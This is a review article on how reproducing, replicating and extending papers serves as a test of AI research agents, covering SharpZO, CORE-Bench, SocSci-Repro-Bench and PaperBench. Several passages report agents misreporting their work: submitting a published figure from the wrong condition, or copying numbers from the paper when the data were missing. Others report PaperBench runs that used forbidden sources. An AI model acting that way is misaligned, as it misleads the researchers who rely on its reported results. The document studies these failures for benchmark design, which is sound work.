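# Reproduction, replication and extension as distinct tests of AI research ability

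## What is the difference between reproducing, replicating and extending a study?

Reproducing someone else's published study means running its original code on its original data to check whether the reported numbers come out. Replicating it, in the sense common in machine learning, means writing new code from the published description and checking whether it gives the same result. Extending it means changing or adding something to answer a question the study left open.

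Researchers reproduce, replicate and extend studies to check and build on one another's work. In the last few years they have also begun to use these tasks to test AI agents. An *agent* is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, files and the web. A *scaffold* is the software that gives the model those tools, its instructions and a loop to work in. Published papers make good tests because the answers are already in print and the tasks resemble real research. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *RECLAIM* is built on 100 machine learning papers, note that reproducing a paper involves most of the steps of research, from installing software to running experiments. But "an AI agent replicated the paper" can describe any of the three tasks, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

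### What the agent gets, what it supplies, what the grader checks

In a reproduction, the agent gets the paper and its *artifacts*, the materials released with it, such as code, data, trained model weights and configuration files. The agent has to get the code installed and working, run the right command and find the right number in the output. The grader compares that number with a *target result*, a specific reported figure with a stated tolerance. CORE-Bench tests reproduction by having agents rerun papers' released code, which is already known to run.

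In a replication, the agent gets the paper without the code and has to write the program itself, usually working with the same public data as the original study. The grader can check the final number, the program or both. An unfinished program produces no number, so graders often use a *rubric*, a list of graded requirements that gives credit for parts of an attempt. The requirements are commonly arranged as a weighted tree. PaperBench, where agents replicate 20 papers from scratch, uses such rubrics. Grading one attempt can mean reading hundreds of pages of logs, and many benchmark builders give that work to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's work.

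In an extension, the agent starts with the study, often its code, and a question the study did not answer. The agent supplies the new experiment and the conclusion. The grader has no published figure to compare against, so they have to judge whether the experiment could have answered the question and whether the conclusion follows from what the agent measured. This is harder than grading a percentage.

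### One claim, three tasks

*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) helps illustrate the differences. It adapts CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can sort satellite photographs by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a forest" and "a photo of a river" and choosing the best match. *Prompt tuning* improves on this without changing CLIP itself, by adjusting a small set of numbers (512 here) that alter the "a photo of a" part of the phrase.

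The usual way to adjust such numbers is backpropagation, which computes the exact direction in which the error falls. Cheap devices built only to run models forward cannot do that. *Zeroth-order* methods get round the problem by estimating the direction. They nudge the numbers *w* a small distance μ along a random vector *u*, then the same distance the other way, and compare the two losses *L*:

gradient estimate = [*L*(*w* + μ*u*) − *L*(*w* − μ*u*)] / 2μ × *u*

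Each estimate takes two forward passes and is very noisy. SharpZO addresses this in two stages. The first, a warm-up, repeatedly draws 40 candidate settings from a probability distribution, scores them and moves the distribution towards the better ones. It also shifts the centre of each draw slightly in the direction where the loss rises fastest, which steers the search towards flat regions, where small errors do little harm. The second stage takes zeroth-order steps as above, but perturbs only about half of the 512 numbers, chosen by a score that Yang and colleagues call Z-pruning.

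Yang and colleagues claim that SharpZO beats other methods that use only forward passes. SharpZO reaches 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a public set of satellite images sorted by land use. Yang and colleagues report the percentages below, all for the same version of CLIP. BBT, BlackVIP and ZIP are the other forward-only methods.

| Method | EuroSAT | Flowers102 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 47.60 | 71.34 | 46.2 |
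| BBT | 70.48 | 82.41 | 47.9 |
| BlackVIP | 73.10 | 70.60 | 44.6 |
| ZIP, as first published | 64.60 | 92.30 | not given |
| ZIP, rerun by the SharpZO authors | 74.19 | 73.00 | 45.5 |
| SharpZO | 79.42 | 88.02 | 45.0 |

Salunkhe and colleagues used the 79.42% as a target result. If a paper states no tolerance, they accept values within a relative 5% of the reported figure, so an agent passes on this result with any value from about 75.4% to 83.4%.

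**Rerunning the code.** SharpZO's code and EuroSAT are both public, and the script downloads CLIP's weights automatically. The agent has to install the libraries, fetch the images, find the settings for EuroSAT (the warm-up step size, for example, is 0.4 there and 1.0 for some other datasets) and start the run. Rerunning includes some training, because the downloadable weights are CLIP's and the 512 numbers have to be tuned again. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the run takes 0.07 hours, or about four minutes, on an H100 graphics processor. If the result is 79%, the released program produces roughly the published number, which an agent can show without knowing what a flat region of a loss function is.

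**Writing the method from the text.** Now suppose that the examiner withholds the code. The agent must program the warm-up, the uphill shift, the gradient estimates, the pruning and the rule for switching between stages. Yang and colleagues give the population size, the learning rates, the pruning interval and the switching rule, which ends the warm-up once validation accuracy has failed to improve by more than 0.01 for ten steps in a row. But their table of settings omits the batch size. Their description of the datasets mentions a "few-shot" setting without giving a number there, whereas the RECLAIM target specifies 16 shots, meaning 16 labelled training images per class. The formula for the pruning mask gives a continuous score for each number, and the agent has to work out that it should keep the top-scoring half. A competent engineer would fill these gaps quickly, but each one requires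 the agent to make a decision that it could have looked up in the original code.

Matching the target number is also a weaker check on the rebuilt program than it looks. Yang and colleagues tested variants of their own method in a set of runs whose best accuracy was the same 79.42%. Accuracy stayed between 76.12% and 78.07% when they replaced Z-pruning with ordinary pruning by magnitude, and was 76.32% when they made the uphill shift five times too large. All of these results fall within the 5% tolerance, so an agent could leave out one of the paper's inventions, or get another badly wrong, and still pass. A grader who wants to know whether the agent rebuilt this particular method has to look at the program as well. The tolerance does exclude the nearest rival, ZIP, but its 74.19% is only a little over one point below the lower edge.

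**Testing whether the advantage holds.** Neither of these tasks tests whether SharpZO is better than the alternatives, which is what most readers would want to know. The target is SharpZO's accuracy on one dataset, and an agent can match it without running any competing method.

One way to find out is to test SharpZO on another dataset. Yang and colleagues' own results show that it could do well or badly there. SharpZO does well on most of the datasets they tried, but on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, it scores below BBT, ZIP and, slightly, untuned CLIP. An agent testing the claim on new data would have to pick a relevant dataset, choose the methods to compare, decide how many repeat runs to make and specify beforehand how large a lead would support the claim.

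The other way to extend the study is to tune the rival methods as carefully as SharpZO. Yang and colleagues chose some of SharpZO's settings separately for each dataset, but ran the rivals with the settings from their original papers. They call this a fair comparison, and it is a common convention, but it leaves open how the rivals would do with equal care. ZIP's results on EuroSAT suggest that this could matter. The ZIP paper limited the method to 5,000 queries to the model. When Yang and colleagues let it run longer, its accuracy rose from 64.60% to 74.19%, and SharpZO's lead shrank from almost 15 points to about 5. On Flowers102, ZIP's accuracy fell from 92.30% to 73.00% in the rerun, so SharpZO beats ZIP there only if the rerun is right. The gap is wide enough that one of the figures may be wrong, and the agent would need to investigate it. A good extension would give each method the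 same tuning effort on held-out data, repeat the runs with different random seeds, and compare the results again. Suppose that ZIP then reached 79% on EuroSAT. SharpZO's 79.42% would still be reproducible and replicable, but the claim that SharpZO is superior on that dataset would no longer hold.

### Why the words clash

The terminology has been confused since before AI agents existed. Different fields use "reproduction" and "replication" for different activities, and one large professional society has swapped its definitions of the two.

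The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), written at the direction of the US Congress, distinguishes reproducing a study from replicating it by the data used. It defines reproducing as recovering another researcher's computational results from the same data, and replicating as repeating a study to test its results or inferences. The accompanying news release, *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), specifies the original data and code for reproducibility, and describes replication as getting consistent results on the same scientific question "but with different data".

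The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, distinguishes reproduction from replication by whose artifacts were used. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current definitions, version 1.1, under which a result is "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the author's own artifacts, and "replicated" when the group obtains it with artifacts it developed completely independently. Version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, used until May 2020, had the terms the other way round. A paper earned the "Results Replicated" badge when another team obtained its main results using, in part, the authors' materials, and "Results Reproduced" when another team obtained them without those materials. ACM swapped the terms on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to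 match usage in the rest of science. The meaning of a "Results Replicated" badge therefore depends on the version under which it was awarded, so readers have to check the version number.

Even after the swap, the ACM and the National Academies do not quite agree. Suppose the agent writes SharpZO from the text and runs it on EuroSAT, so that the code is new but the data are not. Under the National Academies' wording, this is not a replication, because the data are the same, or an ordinary reproduction, because the original code is missing. The ACM would count it as a replication. The current edition of its *Artifact Review and Badging* includes input datasets among a study's artifacts only if the authors created them for the study or the experiment generated them. Other people made EuroSAT, so an independent team can use it and still be replicating the study.

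Most machine learning research uses shared public datasets like these, which is why PaperBench can describe agents as "replicating" papers when they write new code but usually collect no new data. A psychologist or an economist who hears that an agent replicated a study will picture new participants or a new survey, and will assume that the finding itself has passed a second test. But the replication shows only that the method was described well enough to follow and that the agent could follow it. Salunkhe and colleagues use "reproduce" throughout, even for papers that come with no code.

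Economists have a finer set of terms. Michael Clemens, in *The Meaning of Failed Replications* (2017), separates replication tests, which should give the same answer as the original study apart from chance, from robustness tests, which need not. A replication test keeps the original specification and uses either the same sample, which Clemens calls verification, or a new sample from the same population, which he calls reproduction (yet another meaning of that word). A robustness test either changes the specification, which is reanalysis, or applies the original one to a different population, which is extension. Clemens cared about the distinction because it affects how to interpret a mismatch. If a replication test fails by more than chance would explain, somebody has probably made a mistake. If a robustness test gives a different answer, the original work may have been done correctly, and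 the result applies less widely than people thought. The same would be true of SharpZO if a well-tuned ZIP matched its performance.

| Activity | ACM since May 2020 | National Academies | Clemens | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the authors' code on their data | reproduced | reproduced | verification | reproduction |
| Write new code from the paper, same data | replicated | no clear name | verification | replication |
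| Ask the same question of new data | no separate term | replicated | reproduction or extension | new-data replication |
| Change the study to answer a new question | no term | no term | reanalysis or extension | extension |

The rest of this report uses the terms in the right-hand column, even when a benchmark's builders use different ones. *Replication* without a qualifier means writing new code to match the paper's reported result. In machine learning, new-data replication and extension differ only slightly. For example, running SharpZO unchanged against the same competing methods on a sixteenth dataset is new-data replication, while retuning the competing methods is an extension. In both cases the agent must design an experiment and has no published number to match, so as tests of an agent they resemble each other more than they resemble the two tasks in the upper rows.

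### Which skills a task can reveal

"Research ability" is too coarse a term for what these tasks measure. For present purposes it breaks down into seven skills, each of which has come up in the SharpZO example:

- building a working environment, with the right libraries, weights and images on one machine;
- reading code, for instance to find where a script sets its step size;
- understanding a method well enough to know why the warm-up looks for flat regions;
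- filling in unstated details, such as the batch size;
- designing an experiment that gives ZIP and SharpZO an equal chance;
- judging evidence, such as whether a five-point lead means anything without repeat runs;
- choosing a question, which here would mean noticing that the tuning of the rivals is where the claim is most exposed.

A task tests whether an agent can reproduce, replicate or extend a study only if the agent has to do that work itself and the grade depends on it.

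If the examiners provide a machine with every library installed, a correct answer is no evidence that the agent could have installed them. Salunkhe and colleagues give their agents the target number but withhold the configuration that produces it, so the agent has to find the 0.4 setting itself. If the instructions included the full command, the same score would be weaker evidence of its ability. The scaffold also counts as part of what the agent is given, because an instruction to check the baseline before going further supplies judgement that the model may lack.

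Of the two halves, people more often overlook the grade. One agent may study the SharpZO paper closely before running its script, and another may run the script without ever opening the paper. If both get 79%, they get the same mark, which is no evidence that either understood the paper. The pruning variants raise the same problem for replication. The agent has to implement Z-pruning correctly itself, but a grade based on accuracy alone would hardly reflect whether it did.

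Low scores also need careful interpretation, because these tasks run in sequence. An agent that cannot install the libraries never reaches the steps where it could show that it understood the method. Its score of zero is fair evidence about its ability to set up an environment, but almost no evidence about its other research skills.

Choosing a research question is the skill most easily left untested. In every version of the SharpZO exercise above, including the extension, someone other than the agent had already decided what was worth finding out. An extension tests this skill only if the agent chooses the question and the grader assesses that choice.

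Finally, an agent can draw on what its language model learned in training as well as the materials the examiner provides. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested are all newer than the papers and may have trained on the released code. If a model has memorised SharpZO's repository, withholding the code makes little difference, and what the examiner records as a replication may be closer to a reproduction from memory.

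## What does rerunning a paper's own code test?

People often fail to reproduce a paper's results by rerunning its released code. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers tried to reproduce machine learning papers and fully succeeded with only 18 of the 28 that came with both code and data. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collects this result and many like it from other fields, and introduces a benchmark to test whether AI agents can do the task. The launch post, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), calls it "a far more limited task than replication", using "replication" to mean repeating the experiments themselves. The team chose it because automating it would still be useful. Authors could check their code before publishing, journals could check submissions, and researchers could get earlier methods running for comparison.

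### Ninety papers at three levels of difficulty

The papers come from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish their work as *capsules*, packages that hold the code, the data and a description of the required software. Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 capsules and kept 90 that use Python or R, of which 37 are from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. They kept only capsules that they could run themselves, in under 45 minutes, with a fairly simple command, and whose results barely changed from one run to the next. One rejected capsule printed a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. The agent therefore never has to find out whether a paper reproduces. Developers can use 45 of the papers to improve their agents, and the other 45 form the test set.

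Each paper supplies three tasks, one at each level, for 270 in all. The questions are the same at every level, but the agent gets less help at the higher ones.

| Level | What the agent gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The files that a successful run produced | Find the answers in them |
| Medium | The code, the data and a Dockerfile, which is a recipe that installs the right software automatically | Run the Docker command, then find the answers |
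| Hard | The code, the data and the README, the authors' introductory notes | Install the software, work out which command to run, run it, then find the answers |

The questions are about the program's output. In one, the agent must report the test accuracy of a neural network after the tenth round of training, and in another, a correlation shown in a plot of indoor air quality. Each paper has one to eight questions, and the agent must answer all of them correctly to pass the task. Siegel and colleagues gave each task at least one question that an agent could not answer by guessing, such as one whose answer is an open-ended number. They did not ask what the study concluded or why it used a particular method.

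### How close is close enough?

Some programs give a slightly different number each time, for instance because they draw random samples. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times by hand. They accept an answer if it falls inside a 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which one further run should land 95% of the time. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

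*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *t* comes from Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, and is 4.30 for three runs. Under the root, the 1 accounts for scatter in the new run, and the 1/*n* accounts for uncertainty about the mean of the old runs.

Suppose the three runs gave accuracies of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the margin is 4.30 × 0.01 × √(4/3), or about 0.05, and the grader would accept anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. This range is wide for runs that differed by at most 0.02 because three runs give a poor estimate of how much a program's results vary. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow it to about 0.79 to 0.83. An agent that ran a slightly wrong version of the experiment and got 0.77 would pass with the three-run range but fail with the ten-run range.

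This leniency matters for only 17 of the 181 questions, the ones whose answers vary. For the rest, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so a correct answer could fail because of a tiny difference in rounding. Hardly anyone noticed this while agents were mostly giving wrong answers.

The three manual runs also define what counts as correct. If a paper misreports a result, an agent passes by giving the number the code produces. Siegel and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted to test agents, not papers.

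### From 21% to the ceiling

Siegel and colleagues first tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent, their adaptation of it, which added hints and an automatic check on the format of the answer file. CORE-Agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, scoring 60% on Easy, 58% on Medium and 21% on Hard. Unmodified AutoGPT with the same model scored 7% on Hard.

In 2024, CORE-Agent's score fell by two points from Easy to Medium, which adds one ready-made command, and by another 36 from Medium to Hard, which removes the instructions for installing the software. The agent also failed 40% of the Easy tasks, where there is nothing to run, mostly because it had trouble finding and reading the right figure. On that level it answered 88% of the text questions correctly but only 59% of the image questions.

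In one of the Hard failures, a script needed the MultiSpreading component of the network-diffusion library. The agent installed version 0.14.4, but the script needed version 0.6. The agent searched the web for a compatible older version but ran out of budget before finding it. A larger budget would probably not have helped much. When Siegel and colleagues raised the limit from $4 to $10 per task on the development papers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 26% to 31%, because agents that were stuck tended to stay stuck.

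By late 2025, the best score with the standard scaffold was 51%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The benchmark's team had by then rebuilt that scaffold, CORE-Agent, on a different software library. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then ran the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. It scored 78%, against 42% for the same model in CORE-Agent. When the team checked the failures by hand, they found eight tasks where the grader had rejected good answers, in some cases because of the single-point intervals. They also dropped a ninth task because it depended on a dataset that was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, and on 3 December 2025 the team declared the benchmark solved in Kapoor's note *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The benchmark's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the two scores as 77.78% and 95.5%.

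Regrading only re-scored work the agent had already done, but the other correction, changing the scaffold, altered what the agent could do. The effect depended on the model. Switching to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. Kapoor guesses that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

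In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then corrected or removed the benchmark's faulty tasks and those that agents could answer by a shortcut, and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, called CORE-Bench v1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent scored 100% and several other agents missed only one task. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for even a perfect score reaches down to 91%, so accuracy can no longer separate the leading agents.

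They also asked whether agents do as well outside the original three disciplines. CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution") has 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics and two each from economics and computer science. Twelve versions of an agent based on Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, scored between 84% and 100%, so the worst got three tasks wrong. This is decent evidence that the skill is not limited to a few fields, although the form of the task stayed the same. The scores may be slightly too high, because Nadgir and colleagues removed five tasks after looking at the failures in these same 12 runs. Each removal may have been justified, but searching for faults among failed tasks can only raise scores.

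### Why attempts fail

Because most agents score near the maximum, the records of individual runs are more informative than the totals. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in several scaffolds, including the open-source OpenCode. The table below shows their accuracies on CORE-Bench v1.1, in percent. The models' reasoning settings differ between some cells.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
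|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 (Codex CLI) |

CORE-Agent produced both the best and worst scores in the table. It had up to five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes, which may explain some of the differences. In one run, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had already computed the right answer when its time ran out.

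GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, but it passed each of the 19 tasks it failed there in at least one other scaffold. The 51% therefore understates how many of these papers the model can reproduce. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but passed 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of them. Scores can also depend on the version of a scaffold. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later release, in which the agent gave up much sooner.

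Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort the 56 failures in these runs by cause. The largest group, 18 failures, came from wrong metrics or computations. In another 14, the agent ran out of time while trying one repair after another. It gave up without an answer in seven and could not install the necessary software in six. The remaining 11 included slow-running programs, misread figures and rounding errors.

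The task comes closest to requiring some understanding of the study when a model has to choose which metric to report. In one run, GPT-5.4 did all the technical work and computed four scores for a method of classifying drugs. The question was about the version that integrates several kinds of data, but GPT-5.4 reported the score for drug sensitivity alone. But CORE-Agent accounted for 14 of the 18 wrong-metric errors, so these errors can't reflect only what the models understand.

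Most of the work in a successful run is repair. One paper's program kept crashing because its folder had a very long name, which pushed the addresses its processes used to communicate past a 108-byte limit. In several runs, the agent traced the crash to this limit and set the program to load its data in a single process, which let it finish without changing the science. In another run on the same paper, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found the data folder empty because some links pointed to the wrong place. It could have fixed the links, but it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition.

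Nadgir and colleagues compared targeted fixes with rewrites across all the runs. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they diagnosed a problem and applied a targeted fix (269 cases), and 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the original program and wrote their own (59 cases). The gap was about the same, 96% against 68%, on the 26 papers where agents tried both, so differences in difficulty between papers don't fully explain it. Some rewrites were probably last resorts in runs that had already gone badly and that a targeted fix might not have saved.

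An agent that rewrites a paper's code instead of running it is in effect doing a small replication rather than a reproduction. On one of the papers, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could not install a package, so it wrote its own version of the analysis. Although it had the original code to consult, it prepared the data differently and got the wrong number. In OpenCode, the same model resolved the version conflicts one at a time, ran the original code and got the right number.

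### Less tidy materials

Code Ocean capsules are tidier than much of what researchers release. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) used 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, with materials from five online repositories. They removed names and titles from the files but left defects such as file paths that work only on the author's computer. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks. Ten lack the necessary data, and the rest cover only results that matched the paper in each of three manual runs.

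Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. They got every answer right for 78.0% and 35.8% of papers, respectively. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because of missing packages or unusable file paths, while Claude Code always produced one.

The Codex result is surprising because the same model in OpenAI's scaffold scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1. Unlike that test, the study by Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web searches, used messier archives and included papers with code written for Stata, a commercial statistics program. Codex's score also depended on the prompt. It was only 47.2% with the instructions that worked for Claude Code, and rose to 62.1% after the researchers added advice on fixing paths and dependencies. A near-perfect score on one collection of papers therefore doesn't reliably predict the score on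 another, even when the task has the same name.

The ten tasks without data tested whether the agents would admit that they could not get a result. Both did so every time when they had the code but not the published paper, although the example question that Alizadeh and colleagues print offers "No Data" as a possible answer. When the researchers added the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents sometimes copied the number from it. In a further test, the researchers also prompted the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Codex fell to 60.0%. Claude Code scored 70.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues present as a fall from 100%, but it had scored lower with the paper alone. Access to the paper therefore seems to have caused Claude Code's drop, with or without the prompt. With ten tasks and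 three runs of each, the difference between 63% and 70% is only two answers.

In biomedicine, *ClaroAI-Bench* leaves even more of the job to the agent, which has to find a paper's data and code before it can run anything. The benchmark contains 35 papers, all funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Claude Code reproduced 20 of the 33 that involve computation, or 60.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 76%. Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high on reproduction as papers with restricted materials, so many of the failures may reflect the availability of materials more than the agent's ability. CORE-Bench avoids this problem by supplying working code and data, but it therefore doesn't test whether an agent can find them.

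### What people gain from an agent's help

Benchmark scores don't measure how much time an agent would save a researcher, so Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized trial to measure it. They picked one result from each of 20 papers, half of them award-winning machine learning papers and half from social science. Five people with master's degrees in data science attempted ten papers each, five by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, for 50 sessions in total. Those working by hand could search the web but could not use generative AI. Each session had a three-hour limit.

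After adjusting for differences between papers and between people, Nadgir and colleagues estimate that manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as assisted ones. Their standard error implies a range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true ratio may be higher, since five of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the person only had to start the machine and give the agent its task.

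In the other six, people mostly helped decide what to run. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until its human partner told it to check the paper. Another worked out that training all 40 of a paper's models would take more than ten days and asked its partner what to do. They agreed to use the authors' trained models instead.

The agents saved time, but it is less clear that they improved the results. Assisted sessions matched the published number, exactly or within the prediction interval, 18 times out of 25, and manual sessions did so 15 times out of 25. Excluding the five manual sessions that ran out of time, the rates are almost equal, at 72% for assisted sessions and 75% for manual ones. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake by the person or the agent, because nobody had checked beforehand that all 20 results could be reproduced.

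Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the trial. The five participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using an agent. Award-winning papers may be better documented than most, and the team chose only results they expected to take less than 45 minutes of computing. A factor of about two is therefore a reasonable estimate for short, well-documented analyses, but little more than a guess for anything larger.

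### Running a study without understanding it

A high score on CORE-Bench Hard is good evidence that an agent can build a working environment, navigate unfamiliar code, repair what is broken and pick out the right result. The details it has to fill in are mostly library versions and file paths. A high score is no evidence that the agent could design an experiment or choose a research question. An agent can often pass without knowing what the study is about, as with SharpZO.

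Alizadeh and colleagues tested that last kind of knowledge separately by asking the agents to infer each study's research questions from the anonymised code and data. Claude Code recovered 73.5% of the questions and Codex 70.0%. Claude Code's lead in reproducing results was much larger, at 31 points, so Codex's low reproduction score had little to do with comprehension. Claude Code's high reproduction score didn't mean that it understood whole studies either, since it recovered the full set of research questions for only a third of the papers.

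An agent can reproduce a result and still be a poor judge of whether it succeeded. After each attempt, Nadgir and colleagues asked five versions of the Codex CLI agent how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, although that number had no bearing on whether the final answer was right. A researcher who used the agents' confidence to decide which reproductions to check would do no better than picking at random.

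People who reproduce a study by hand usually learn something about its code, data and argument. Nadgir and colleagues point out that their trial did not measure this learning, so researchers may have saved time partly by learning less. That matters little to a journal that wants to know whether the code runs, but a good deal to someone who plans to build on the study and has to know how it works.

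## What does rebuilding a method from its paper test?

An agent that replicates a paper must write the code from scratch. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets this task for 20 Spotlight and Oral papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Few attempts succeed completely, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on how the examiners give credit for unfinished work.

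### Twenty papers without their code

The agent gets the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clarify ambiguities and mark some parts as out of scope. It can browse the web but may not open the authors' repository or any other replication online. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

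The agent must submit a complete codebase with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs every experiment. The examiners copy the codebase to a clean machine with one A10 GPU and run the script there. They look for results only in the files that this run creates or changes, so an agent gains nothing by typing the paper's numbers into a results file beforehand.

Starace and colleagues left out papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4 or new data from people, and papers too vague to replicate from the text. The addendum also answers some of the questions that the remaining papers leave open. An addendum for SharpZO would probably have included the missing batch size. These choices make the test fair, but also easier than replicating a paper picked at random.

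### How a rubric adds up to a score

Two engineers drafted a rubric for each paper, and one of the paper's authors then checked it. The rubric is a tree whose root is the requirement that the agent has replicated the paper's core contributions. The root branches into the separate contributions, then the parts of each, down to items small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. One such item, for a paper on reinforcement learning, requires the program to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these bottom-level items, which the agent does not see.

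The rubric items come in three kinds. The items below are for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will get wrong after an update.

| Kind of item | What the judge decides | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the source code appear to implement this correctly? | The program generates a given model's predictions on the test set and scores them by exact match | 3,674 |
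| Execution | Did running the script carry this out? | The script has tested the method without one of its components in every setting and recorded the scores | 4,076 |
| Result match | Do the outputs agree with the paper? | Removing that component lowers the average score in every setting | 566 |

In principle the result items would be enough, since an agent that matches all the results has replicated the paper. Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds to give agents credit for progress towards results they didn't reach. Code items alone would not be enough, because nobody can be sure that a program is correct without running it.

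An LLM judge marks each bottom-level item 1 or 0. The score then moves up the tree. If a requirement has *n* parts, with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, its own score is their weighted average:

*S* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

The score at the root is the agent's score for the paper, and the average over the 20 papers is its PaperBench score.

Suppose a simplified rubric gives code a weight of 2, and execution and results a weight of 1 each. One agent writes most of the program correctly (0.8), gets half of the experiments to run (0.5) and matches a tenth of the results (0.1), so it scores (2 × 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.55. Another agent writes less of the code correctly (0.6) but gets half of the experiments to run and matches half of the results, so it scores (2 × 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.55. The two agents get the same score even though the second reproduced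 five times as many of the paper's results.

The rubric's writers weighted each part by how important they thought it was, so a branch does not count for more just because it contains more items. Each paper contributes one-twentieth of the final score, although the rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 items. Starace and colleagues suggest that thousands of separate requirements partly make up for the small number of papers, but this is only partly true because items from the same paper tend to fail together. For example, a script that crashes early could cause most of the 1,815 execution items in the longest rubric to fail at once.

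### What agents and people scored in 2025

Starace and colleagues broke down the first results by kind of item, which makes them easier to interpret than most later ones, though they are now mainly of historical interest. They gave each agent up to 12 hours per paper and ran it three times on each. In their main set-up, a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less.

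Most of the models stopped long before their time was up, saying they had either finished or met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option of finishing early and prompted the model to take one step at a time. It raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, which reversed their order. The table gives the average scores in percent.

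| | Overall | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Claude's 21% on PaperBench came almost entirely from code that looked right. It matched less than 1% of the results, by weight. If code items carried only half of the rubrics' weight, Claude's scores on the three kinds of item would give it at most about 18.6% overall. Code items must therefore carry more than half, at least on the papers where Claude did well, so an agent could score quite highly without recovering any of a paper's findings.

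The agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes when the examiners ran them, although the limit was 12 hours. Some of these papers involve a lot of training, so probably few of the scripts ran the full experiments.

The human scores come from eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Starace and colleagues collected three independent attempts at each of four of the papers, matching each person to a paper they felt confident about. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one on each paper continue. The participants worked part-time, mostly with the same kind of graphics processor as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The 41.4% is the average score of the best attempts on three papers after 48 hours of work, including time when experiments ran unattended. The fourth paper is excluded because the attempt on it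 ended at 24 hours. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%.

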